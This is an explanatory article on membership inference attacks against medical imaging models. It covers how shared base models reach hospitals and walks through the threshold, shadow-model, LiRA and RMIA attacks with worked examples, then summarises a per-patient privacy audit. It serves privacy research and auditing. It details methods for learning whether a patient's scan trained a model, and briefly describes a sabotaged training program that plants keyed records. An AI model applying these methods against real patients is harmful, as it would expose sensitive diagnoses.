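# Membership inference against medical imaging models, and the risk when hospitals share and reuse them

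## Scan classifiers, shared models and the question of membership

A membership inference attack is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was used to train a machine-learning model. In medical imaging the record is a scan, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular patient's mammogram or chest X-ray was among the images a hospital used to build its diagnostic software. The attacker needs a copy of the scan but not access to the hospital's archive. They submit it to the finished model as any other user would and check the output for signs that the scan was in the training set.

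By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,039 AI tools for imaging, nearly 80% of all the AI devices on its list, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much membership inference against such tools endangers patients. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect attacks on some individual patients, even where the same attack barely beats guessing on average. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that the attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. Both sides use the same terms and a handful of shared measures, and much of their disagreement is over which measure to trust.

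### From labelled scans to a score

Training a chest X-ray classifier requires many X-rays, each with a list of findings. CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital dataset that appears often in this literature, has 224,313 X-rays from 64,539 patients. Software extracted its labels, which cover 14 common chest conditions, from the radiologists' written reports.

The classifier is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The smaller models that Knolle and colleagues trained have about 1.5 million parameters. During training, the network processes the scans in batches and turns each scan into scores. A formula measures how far the scores are from the labels, a distance called the loss, and the training program changes every parameter slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this for each batch and goes through the whole collection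 many times.

Developers usually distort the images during training. *TorchXRayVision* (Cohen, Viviano and colleagues, 2021) describes a free software library of chest X-ray datasets and pretrained models. To train the library's own models, Cohen and colleagues rotated each X-ray by up to 45 degrees, shifted it by up to 15% and rescaled it by up to 10%. This makes it harder for a network to fit the pixels of any one patient's X-ray, because it never gets exactly the same picture twice.

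After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, and it gives each new X-ray a score for each finding. In the sample run on the *TorchXRayVision* library's PyPI page (PyPI is the public index of Python software), one X-ray gets 0.69 for a nodule, 0.64 for a mass, 0.19 for pneumonia and 0.01 for a hernia, along with 14 others. The scores do not add up to one, because a patient can have several conditions at once.

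A classifier's score is its confidence in a label. A hospital's screen might show it as a 78% chance of pneumonia, but it is not quite a probability. Cohen and colleagues rescale their scores so that 0.5 falls on the best cut-off for each disease, and a model whose training data had no labels for a finding returns a meaningless number for it. Rescaling need not hinder an attacker, who only needs a number that tends to be higher for scans in the training set.

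### Why hospitals start from another institution's model

Few hospitals train a model from scratch. In Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024), Kiraly, Baur and colleagues call building a medical model this way "cost prohibitive". It takes computing power, experts to label the images and a great deal of data, which privacy rules often stop institutions from pooling. For rare conditions there may not be enough scans. On PyPI, the TorchXRayVision developers call training from scratch a waste of time for researchers with a clinical question to answer.

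Hospitals with few scans usually rely on transfer learning. A hospital takes a base model that another institution has trained on a large collection and trains it further on its own scans to get a fine-tuned model. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, note that this is now common in healthcare, where accuracy matters and data are scarce. The base model already has broad features that carry over from one image collection to another, so the hospital needs fewer scans and fewer passes over them.

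*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published chest X-ray classifiers on 12 datasets from six countries. When the models were set to catch 95% of abnormalities, the best one correctly cleared about 37% of negative examinations. Most did worse on hospitals' own collections than on the public benchmarks, and a TorchXRayVision model lost 15 percentage points. That gap is a fair reason for a hospital to want to train a base model locally rather than use it as it comes, though the study did not test whether local training closes it.

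A hospital can adapt a base model in two main ways. In the one that needs less computation, the hospital freezes the model and discards only its final step, which turns features into disease scores. The rest of the model converts each scan into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes the image. The hospital then trains a small classifier on the embeddings, which amounts to retraining the last layers. Very little data can be enough. Kiraly and colleagues report that tuberculosis classifiers trained on the embeddings of 45 X-rays did no worse than radiologists on an outside dataset. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compares Google's CXR Foundation with Microsoft's MedImageInsight in the same way, using identical small classifiers on top of each.

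The alternative is to let training adjust every layer, starting from the base model's parameters instead of random numbers. This is more flexible but needs more computing, and it is not always more accurate. Kiraly and colleagues report that, for tuberculosis and severe COVID-19, small classifiers on frozen embeddings beat a model fine-tuned on the entire dataset.

The choice between freezing the base and fine-tuning the whole model also determines which parameters can carry traces of which patients. With a frozen base, the local patients influence only the small classifier on top, and the layers beneath it reflect only the first institution's data. With full fine-tuning, both groups of patients influence the same parameters. Either way, the model has two sets of possible members, and an attacker may be interested in only one.

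### How the models reach their users

Many base models are files that nobody can recall once they are released. TorchXRayVision users choose a model by its training dataset, and the library downloads the weights from GitHub. The options include models trained on CheXpert, on MIMIC-CXR (377,110 X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center) and on PadChest, from the University of Alicante, so anyone who downloads one knows whose patients it was trained on. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the model trained on several datasets together, *densenet121-res224-all*, as a 28.4-megabyte file under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

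Google distributes several of its medical models in the same way. Its image encoder MedSigLIP is available to download and free for research and commercial use, according to Google Research's *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, and Google provides an example of how to fine-tune it.

Other models stay on their owner's servers, and users reach them through a web service. CXR Foundation began this way. According to *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022), users could send in an X-ray and get its features back, but Google kept the weights, so nobody outside the company could adjust the inner layers. By late 2024 Google had released weights for its X-ray, pathology and skin models, but its CT model, trained on scans and reports from more than 500,000 cases, was still available only as a web service.

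Kiraly and colleagues write that some weights stay private because certain datasets have terms that forbid releasing models trained on them, or raise other sensitivities. Web services have a drawback for hospitals, which must send images out to use them. Google's research services accept only de-identified data and only for research. For users who cannot accept this arrangement, Google also packages some models so that a hospital can run them as a service in an environment it manages.

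*Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) covers the clearance of a commercial chest X-ray program that is reportedly among the first derived from a foundation model, a large general-purpose base model. Vendors can also sell the ability to adapt a model. Under a deal announced in October 2026, the company HOPPR is to let healthcare providers fine-tune its base models and deploy the results through another company's platform (*HOPPR, CARPL.ai Announce Collaboration*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

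These routes give an attacker different levels of access. A web service or a vendor's product normally gives only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send the model inputs and read its outputs but can't see its parameters. A downloaded model includes the parameters. Knolle and colleagues consider attacks that use the parameters the larger threat, but exclude them from their study as unrealistic against a carefully deployed model. Jebreel and Sánchez think access to the parameters adds little, because the best single clue to membership is the loss on a given scan, which an attacker can calculate from the outputs and the correct label. Most of the research therefore assumes black-box access. The attacks that Knolle and colleagues study can work with a single query to the target model.

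### When membership matters

The harm of being identified as a member of a training set depends on who else is in it. If a regional screening programme trains a model on the X-rays of everyone it has examined, an attacker who establishes that a neighbour's X-ray was used learns that the neighbour went for screening, which most people would not mind. But if the model comes from a cancer centre that trained it only on its own cancer patients, the same attack reveals that the neighbour has been diagnosed with cancer.

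Knolle and colleagues point to a model of the second sort, which predicts from routine blood tests and clinical data whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says, "The more specific the training cohort is, the larger the privacy risk." Jebreel and colleagues accept this principle and add mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes as examples, but they object that the conditions for learning something certain about a person rarely hold.

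In membership inference, the attacker already has a scan, and usually the patient's name, and tries to learn whether the scan was used to train the model. Two other privacy attacks are easy to confuse with it. Reconstruction recovers the image itself, and is mainly a worry with generative models, which can produce pictures very close to real patients' scans, as RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* describes. Re-identification starts from a nameless record and works out whose it is.

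### How researchers score an attack

Most attacks exploit overfitting, which means fitting the training data much better than new data. In an extreme case, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*) trained a network on Texas hospital records to identify each patient's main procedure. It was right on all of the training records but only 53% of new ones, so a correct answer was itself a hint of membership. Developers of clinical models try to avoid such severe overfitting, and Jebreel and colleagues count an attack as a real threat only if it works on models whose accuracy falls by no more than ten percentage points on new data. Attacks can still work when the accuracy gap is small, because a model can be right equally often on training scans and new ones but noticeably more confident about the training scans. The leading attacks, LiRA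 and RMIA, detect this difference with the help of other models trained for comparison.

The attack gives each scan a score, and the attacker picks a threshold above which to flag a scan as a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Researchers use the attack AUC ("area under the curve") to compare attacks without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 means random guessing and 1.0 means a perfect attack.

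Knolle and colleagues apply the same measure to one record at a time. They train 200 models, half with the record and half without, and estimate how often a model from the first half is more confident about it than a model from the second. A dataset can have an overall AUC near 0.5 even if a few of its records have AUCs near 1.0.

The ordinary AUC also counts performance at thresholds no attacker would use. If an attack finds most members but also flags a third of all non-members, its positive results are of little use. Recent papers therefore report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, typically 0.1% or less.

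Even that leaves out how likely the person was to be a member in the first place. This is the membership prior, p. Experimenters have usually tested attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which fixes the prior at 50%. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic in most cases where exposure would matter. In their example, a hospital trains a model on the patients it admitted during an epidemic, and the non-members are everybody else in the city. What an attacker needs to know is the precision, the share of flagged people who really are members, and it depends on all three quantities:

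precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The numerator is the fraction of all candidates who are members and get flagged. The denominator adds the non-members who get flagged too. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and try it on 10,000 people:

| Membership prior | Members among 10,000 | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
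| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5 | about 98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 9 | about 85% |
| 1% | 100 | 5 | about 10 | about 34% |

The attack is the same in every row. At a prior of 50%, its positive results are almost always right, but at 1% about two in three are wrong because there are so many more non-members to misclassify.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is a member by TPR/FPR, which here is 50, so odds of 1 to 1 become 50 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 2. Catching more members does not help much if false positives rise as well. Jayaraman and colleagues describe a theoretical attack that flags about 99% of members and only 1% of non-members. With 100 non-members for every member, about half of the records it flags are non-members.

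However, the prior for the same model varies with what the attacker already knows. Someone who knows that a colleague had a scan at the hospital and in the year the training data came from starts with a much higher prior than someone trying names from a phone book.

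## How an attack tells a training patient from a stranger

Classifiers tend to be slightly more confident about the scans in their training set than about new ones, because training repeatedly lowers the loss on the training scans. It lowers the loss on a new scan only to the extent that the scan resembles them. For most classifiers the loss is −ln(p), where p is the model's confidence in the correct label, so a confidence of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31 and one of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03.

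To use this difference, an attacker needs the scan, its correct label and the model's confidence in that label. An attacker who doesn't know whether the patient had pneumonia, for example, doesn't know which of the model's scores to read. But someone who has the scan may well have the radiologist's report too.

### One threshold for every scan

A simple attack flags a scan as training data if the model's confidence on it exceeds a fixed threshold. An even simpler one ignores confidence and flags every scan the model classifies correctly. If a model is right on 95% of its training scans and 85% of new ones, this second attack flags 95% of the training scans and 85% of the new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) proved that the difference between these two rates equals, on average, the model's drop in accuracy from training data to new data, here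 ten percentage points. Overfitting is therefore enough to leak some information about which scans were used in training.

An attack can succeed even when a model does not overfit. Yeom and colleagues designed a training program that plants extra records in the training set, each derived from a real record with a secret key. Anyone with the key can derive the same extra record from a patient's data, submit it and check whether the model returns the planted answer. On ordinary inputs, the model is nearly as accurate as one trained without the planted records. The attack requires sabotaging the training program, but it shows that a small gap between training and test accuracy does not guarantee privacy.

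A fixed confidence threshold can also lead to errors on both easy and hard scans. Any competent model will be confident about a sharp X-ray of a large pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), whether or not it was trained on that X-ray, so the attacker flags it as a training scan either way. A blurred X-ray with a rare finding might get a confidence of 0.3 from a model trained without it and 0.8 from a model trained with it. Despite this large difference, the attacker will miss the scan if the threshold is above 0.8.

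*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested the threshold attack on a network trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of objects and animals. The network classified 92% of new images correctly. On an equal mix of members and non-members, the attack guessed correctly 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, none were. The attack could therefore pick out images that were not in the training set, but it was useless for picking out those that were. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught no members.

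### The first reference models

An older attack, from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, is more complex. An attacker can see the target model's outputs but does not know which of them belong to members, so Shokri and colleagues trained other models to imitate the target. They called these shadow models, and many later papers call them reference models.

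The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data, trains several reference models on it, and queries each one with its own training records and an equal number of held-out records. The attacker knows which records each model was trained on, so they can label every output "in" or "out" and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then run that classifier on the target model's output.

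Shokri and colleagues tried this on models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had built, without knowing what kind of model the services used. One dataset held records of 67,330 hospital stays in Texas, and the task was to predict which of the 100 most common procedures was the patient's main one. Google's model predicted the procedure correctly for 66% of its training records and 51% of new ones. The attack used ten reference models and was tested on an equal mix of members and non-members. Its precision was above 70% for half of the procedures and above 85% for more than 20 of them.

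The attack's precision depended heavily on the number of possible labels. On shopping records, it was 94% when the model sorted customers into 100 types but only 51% when it sorted them into two. This result is for an older attack, so it doesn't show that a model separating benign from malignant is safe from newer ones. Overfitting alone did not explain how much a model leaked, since one of the Amazon models overfitted more than Google's but leaked less.

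When Carlini and colleagues reran the "in or out" classifier attack on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of members. The classifier has much the same weakness as the fixed threshold. It takes account of the label, so it can treat pneumonia differently from a fracture, but it applies one standard to every pneumonia scan, no matter how easy or hard each is to classify.

### LiRA: one standard per scan

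Carlini and colleagues built LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, to fix this. An attacker who uses it tries to learn how models behave on one particular scan when it is in the training set, and how they behave on the same scan when it isn't. There are four steps:

1. The attacker gathers scans like those the hospital used and trains many reference models on random selections of them. Half of the models get the patient's scan and half do not.
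2. The attacker submits the scan to every reference model, notes the confidence p in the correct label, and converts it with the formula logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. From the models that had the scan, the attacker takes the mean and variance of the logits. These two numbers define a bell curve, the "in" curve. The remaining models give the "out" curve.
4. The attacker submits the scan to the target model, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve. This is the likelihood ratio, and a high value suggests a member.

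The attack uses the logit of the model's confidence because confidences bunch up near 1, where bell curves fit badly. The logit has no upper limit, so confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Carlini and colleagues plotted the confidence, the loss and the logit, and only the logit was roughly bell-shaped.

With the bell curves, an attacker can train far fewer models. An attacker who simply counted how many "out" models were as confident as the target would need at least 1,000 of them to establish a false positive rate of 0.1%. Fitting a bell curve takes only a mean and a variance, and the attacker can then estimate probabilities in its far tail without having observed a value there.

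The attack uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at any given false positive rate than one that thresholds the likelihood ratio. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, point out that this makes LiRA the best possible attack when the scores follow bell curves. In practice the attacker estimates the curves from a limited number of models, so the guarantee is only approximate.

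### Two patients with the same confidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target model gives a confidence of 0.97 in the correct label for each of two patients' X-rays. An attacker using a fixed threshold would have to treat the two patients alike. One patient has an unusual X-ray. Models trained without it are typically about 73% confident (a logit of 1), while models trained with it reach about 98% (a logit of 4). The other patient has a typical X-ray. Models are about 88% confident without it and 89% with it, so the two distributions of confidence almost coincide.

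| | Unusual patient | Typical patient |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's confidence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Target model's logit | 3.48 | 3.48 |
| Centre of the "out" curve | 1 | 2.0 |
| Centre of the "in" curve | 4 | 2.1 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of both curves | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 19 | about 1.15 |

With a spread of 1, the height of a bell curve is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from its centre. For the unusual patient, 3.48 lies 0.52 from the "in" centre and 2.48 from the "out" centre, so the "in" curve is about 19 times as high at that point. For the typical patient, the distances are 1.38 and 1.48, so the "in" curve is only 1.15 times as high. A confidence of 0.97 is also on the high side for the typical patient, but it is almost as likely if the patient was not a member as if they were, so it is hardly evidence of membership.

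The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds of membership. An attacker who initially put the unusual patient's chance of being a member at 1% should now put it at about 16%. For the typical patient, the estimate should rise from 1% to 1.15%.

The ratio of 19 is for one trained model. If the hospital retrained from scratch on the same patients, the confidence would come out a little differently, and so would the ratio. The distance between the two curves relative to their spread stays the same for each patient. It is (μ_in − μ_out)/σ, where μ is a curve's centre and σ its spread. Tobaben and colleagues proved that, given enough data and unlimited reference models, this quantity determines the attacker's true positive rate at each false positive rate. It is 3 for the unusual patient and 0.1 for the typical one. By their formula, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA would identify the unusual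 patient in about 46% of the models trained on their scan and the typical patient in about 0.14%.

Knolle and colleagues use the same quantities to calculate the attack AUC of a single record:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out)/√(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve to the left of a point. The formula gives 0.98 for the unusual patient and 0.53 for the typical one.

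To find out why the curves are so far apart for some records, Carlini and colleagues put 1,000 unusual images at a time into a training set of 50,000. The curves moved somewhat further apart than usual for images from a slightly different source, and much further apart for images with deliberately wrong labels. A model can classify an ordinary image correctly because it trained on thousands of similar ones. If nothing else in the training set resembles an image, the model gets it right only if it trained on that image.

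### What each ingredient adds

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 reference models on CIFAR-10, and built it up one piece at a time from the fixed-threshold attack. These are the shares of members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Attack | Members caught |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each image | 1.7% |
| The same, with logits | 1.9% |
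| The same, with bell curves | 5.6% |
| The same, with several queries per image | 8.4% |

The extra queries in the last row are mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image. Developers distort images during training, so the target model may have trained on those copies too. Knolle and colleagues do something similar in most of their imaging experiments, using 16 altered versions of each scan.

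An overall rate of 8.4% is modest, but vulnerability varies widely between models. Overfitted models were generally easier to attack, but Carlini and colleagues found that one model could be 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same gap between training and test accuracy. More accurate models also tended to leak more. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues report that attacks were much less successful against models that combine several safeguards against overfitting.

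The attacker also has to guess how the hospital built its model, but the guess need not be perfect. In one test, the attack identified 5% of members when the reference models had the same architecture as the target and 4% when they had a related one. The attack worked equally well when the reference models and the target shared no training images, as long as the images came from the same kind of source. When the images came from a different source, it identified fewer members at low false positive rates. Against a hospital's model, an attacker with X-rays from a similar population would therefore do better than one with X-rays from elsewhere.

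### Doing without the "in" models

The version of LiRA described so far, the online version, requires the attacker to train new models for each new scan or batch of scans they want to check. In the offline version, they train only "out" models, once and in advance, without the patients they are after. Without an "in" curve they can't calculate a ratio, so they work out how likely a non-member would be to get a confidence at least as high as the target model's. If that is very unlikely, they flag the scan as a likely member.

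In the invented example, about 0.7% of "out" models would give the unusual patient a confidence of 0.97 or more, compared with about 7% for the typical patient. The attacker can still tell the two apart, but less clearly than with the ratios of 19 and 1.15, because without an "in" curve they can't see that the typical patient's score would be about as likely whether or not the model was trained on that patient's data.

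Researchers disagree about how much the shortcut weakens the attack. Carlini and colleagues report a small loss on CIFAR-10, where the share of members identified fell from 8.4% to 7.1%. But Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code and got much weaker results from the offline version, and they note that two other groups did too. In their tests, the offline version reached an AUC of 0.55 with 127 "out" models, barely better than guessing, while the online version reached 0.72 with 254 models.

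### RMIA: a pool of other records

Few attackers will train 254 medical models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) for attackers with only one or two reference models, perhaps downloaded ones.

A single reference model gives only one confidence value per scan, which is not enough to draw a curve. The RMIA attacker instead divides the target model's confidence by the reference model's. Suppose the target model gives both patients 0.97, while the reference model gives the unusual patient 0.73 and the typical patient 0.88. The ratios are then 0.97/0.73 = 1.33 and 0.97/0.88 = 1.10. These ratios are hard to interpret on their own because the target model may be more confident than the reference model about every scan, in which case 1.33 might not be unusually high.

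The attacker therefore calculates the same ratio for a pool of other scans. The patient's score is the share of the pool with lower ratios. In a pool of 500, a ratio of 1.33 scores 0.98 if 490 scans have lower ratios, and a ratio of 1.10 scores 0.60 if 300 do. The cutoff sets the error rate, so an attacker who flags everyone above 0.95 should wrongly flag about 5% of non-members. In the full method, a scan counts toward the score only if the patient's ratio exceeds its ratio by a set factor. Zarifzadeh and colleagues use 2, but found that the exact value makes little difference.

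The attacker doesn't have to know which scans in the pool were members, and the pool can be fairly small. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked almost as well with 2,500 images as with 25,000, although the AUC dropped by about four points with 250.

One correction remains. In theory, the attacker should divide by the average confidence of models trained with the scan and models trained without it, but they have only models trained without it. Zarifzadeh and colleagues estimate the missing half with a straight line:

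confidence with the scan ≈ a × (confidence without it) + (1 − a)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller it is, the bigger the assumed effect of training on the scan. With a = 0.3, a scan that gets 0.73 from the reference model would get about 0.92 from a model trained on that scan. The attacker chooses a by trying different values in attacks on a model whose members they know and keeping the one that works best.

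The table shows the AUCs that Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The RMIA column is for the offline version.

| Reference models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | not possible | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

By this measure, RMIA achieves most of its performance with one reference model, but extra models help much more at very low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA identified 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.2% with 127.

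It is less clear which attack is better when the attacker has many reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found RMIA ahead at the lowest false positive rates even with 254 models. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues say that newer attacks do not beat LiRA once the attacker has more than 128, and cite a study in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than RMIA at a false positive rate of 0.1%. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) also treats LiRA as the state of the art for an attacker with enough reference models. For medical models, the difference in how much computation the attacks need probably matters more. Knolle and colleagues attacked TorchXRayVision's CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR models using only the same library's PadChest model as a reference. They did not need to train a reference model, and an attacker could do the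 same on an ordinary computer.

### Classifiers that report several findings

LiRA and RMIA were made for classifiers that choose one label from a list, with confidences that add up to one. Chest X-ray models score each finding separately, so a patient with several findings has no single "confidence in the correct label" for the attack to use.

Knolle and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling the outputs. They turn each confidence p into odds, p/(1 − p), and divide by the total odds of all findings, so that the resulting shares add up to one. This is equivalent to replacing the sigmoid function with a softmax. Then they add up the shares for the findings that the patient really has.

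Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives confidences of 0.9 for pleural effusion, 0.8 for an enlarged heart and 0.1 for a collapsed lung, and that the patient has only the first two. The odds are 9, 4 and 0.11, which total 13.11. The share of the two correct findings is 13/13.11, or about 0.99. The attacker takes the logit of this share, about 4.8, and continues as before. This adaptation needs only the confidences that any user receives.

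Knolle and colleagues tried modeling all of the patient's findings jointly, with a bell curve in several dimensions. This more obvious solution worked less well, probably because an attacker needs more reference models to estimate such a curve accurately.

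## The case that individual patients face a serious risk

Knolle and colleagues argue that researchers should measure privacy risk separately for each patient, because each patient whose scan is used for training bears that risk alone. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle told Physics World. The study grew out of Knolle asking whether he would give his own data to train a medical model.

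An average can hide a serious risk to individual patients. Suppose that 100 patients out of 10,000 have an attack AUC of 0.99 and the other 9,900 have 0.5. The mean is 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, although 100 people are badly exposed. Many recent papers instead report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, which can also hide individual risk. If an attack completely exposes one member in 1,000 and nobody else, its true positive rate is only about 0.1%. Knolle and colleagues therefore want privacy audits to report results for each person who contributed data, or for each record if a dataset has no patient identifiers.

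In the Technical University of Munich's statement *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), Daniel Rueckert, one of the senior authors, says, "This is not a tolerable risk." Knolle describes a hypothetical person there who recovers from cancer, lets researchers use their data and years later applies for supplementary health insurance. The insurer has learned, through a data broker or a risk profile, that the applicant's data helped to train a tumour model. It raises the premium, and the applicant may never find out why. Ben Glocker, another co-author, worries about disease-specific models and models built from a single hospital's patients, as Ntumba reports for Imperial College London.

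Georg Kaissis, also a senior author, suggests that an attacker might reach the model through a hospital network and get the patient's data from a cyberattack. Some hospitals use federated learning, which lets them train a model together without pooling their images. Knolle and colleagues point out that this gives no protection against the attack, which needs only the finished model.

### Two hundred models for each dataset

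The audit covers seven clinical datasets. Five consist of images:

| Dataset | Images | Patients | What the models predict | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest conditions | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | the same 14 conditions | 0.85 |
| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | breast density, in four grades | 0.94 |
| FairVision | 28,542 images of the retina | 28,542 | healthy, or one of six eye-disease categories | 0.82 |
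| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin photographs | unknown | benign growth, malignant growth or neither | 0.87 |

The other two are PTB-XL, with 21,799 electrocardiograms, and MIMIC-IV-ED, with 418,007 records from an emergency department. The diagnostic AUC in the last column measures how well the model detects conditions. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, averaged over conditions. For CheXpert, the average covers only five of the 14 conditions.

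An ordinary evaluation attacks one target model, testing every record in the dataset. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients, so every patient was a member for 100 models and a non-member for the other 100.

The researchers sampled patients rather than single images because, in early trials, sampling images individually produced scores that were too low for patients with several similar images. Some of the models trained without one of a woman's mammograms had trained on another that was nearly identical, which would have moved the "out" curve closer to the "in" curve.

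Poorly trained models would have leaked simply because they overfitted, so Knolle and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. They distorted the images during training, used weight decay (which pulls the parameters towards zero) and averaged the parameters over successive training steps. They kept only the version of each model that did best on new data. For each dataset, they tried 50 combinations of training settings and chose the one with the best diagnostic performance. The finished models came within a few percentage points of published results, although each had trained on only about half of the data. They estimate that repeating all the experiments would take about 900 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

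### What a patient's score means

In the audit, each record has an "in" curve from the 100 models trained with it and an "out" curve from the other 100. The record's attack AUC depends on how far apart these curves are relative to their spread. The invented patient with the unusual X-ray has an AUC of 0.98, and the one with the typical X-ray has an AUC of 0.53.

A patient's score is the highest score among their records, because an attacker who confirms one scan has confirmed the patient.

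Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect attack success. This is a little generous at the lower end. If the two curves have equal spreads, the AUC fixes both the distance between them and the true positive rate at any false positive rate:

| Attack AUC for one record | Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | True positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
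|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.1 | 0.14% |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 22% |
| 0.98 | 3.0 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 0.999 | 4.4 | 90% |

An attacker who allows very few false alarms would detect a patient at 0.95 in about one in five of the models trained on that patient's scan, more than 100 times the rate for the typical patient. For a patient at 0.999, the attacker would succeed nine times out of ten.

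### Low averages and a few very high scores

Knolle and colleagues also measured the ordinary average, by attacking ten target models with LiRA and 190 reference models. The resulting curves stayed close to the line for random guessing. Yet in all seven datasets a small group of patients had high individual scores. Most patients had low ones, so the averages were accurate as averages. (The same paper's attack on public X-ray models is a separate experiment and gives only averages.)

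The number of exposed patients grew with the size of the model. Knolle and colleagues tested this on CheXpert and on the skin photographs, using wide residual networks (WRN), which are a common type of image classifier, and vision transformers (ViT), a newer and generally larger type. These are the results for the skin photographs:

| Model | Share with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more | Roughly how many of the 16,523 |
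|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-2, about 1.5 million parameters | none | 0 |
| WRN-40-4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or 2 |
| ViT-B/16, images 64 pixels wide | 1 in 1,000 | 17 |
| ViT-B/16, images 128 pixels wide | 1 in 10 | 1,650 |

The last of these models was also much better at diagnosis than the residual networks. A developer choosing on diagnostic performance alone would pick it, even though it exposes a tenth of the people in its dataset.

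Model size alone may not explain the differences in the table. The largest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, is between two versions of the same architecture that differ in image size. Knolle and colleagues also had too little computing power to tune each model separately, so they trained the larger ones with the settings that had worked best for the smallest. A large model with unsuitable settings may fit its training data more closely than a well-tuned one would.

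The skin dataset is also the least like a hospital's archive. Its photographs come from two online dermatology atlases and have no patient identifiers, so Knolle and colleagues counted each photograph as a separate patient. If some people appear in several photographs, their scores are probably too low, for the same reason as in the early trials with individually drawn images.

In CheXpert, a much larger dataset, exposure also rose with model size, but attack success was generally lower. The vision transformers were worse at diagnosis than the residual networks on this dataset, so a hospital that chose one would have taken on extra exposure with no diagnostic benefit. Knolle and colleagues suggest that pretraining on everyday photographs helps less with greyscale medical images. They advise checking whether the gain from a larger model is worth having.

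Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found a similar effect in much smaller models. They used the same 200-model design but froze the base model and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings. With embeddings from RAD-DINO, a radiology base model, 1.4% of CheXpert patients had an attack AUC of 0.9 or more when the classifier was linear. Adding one layer of 512 units raised that share to 59.6% without improving diagnostic AUC (0.766, against 0.772 for the linear classifier).

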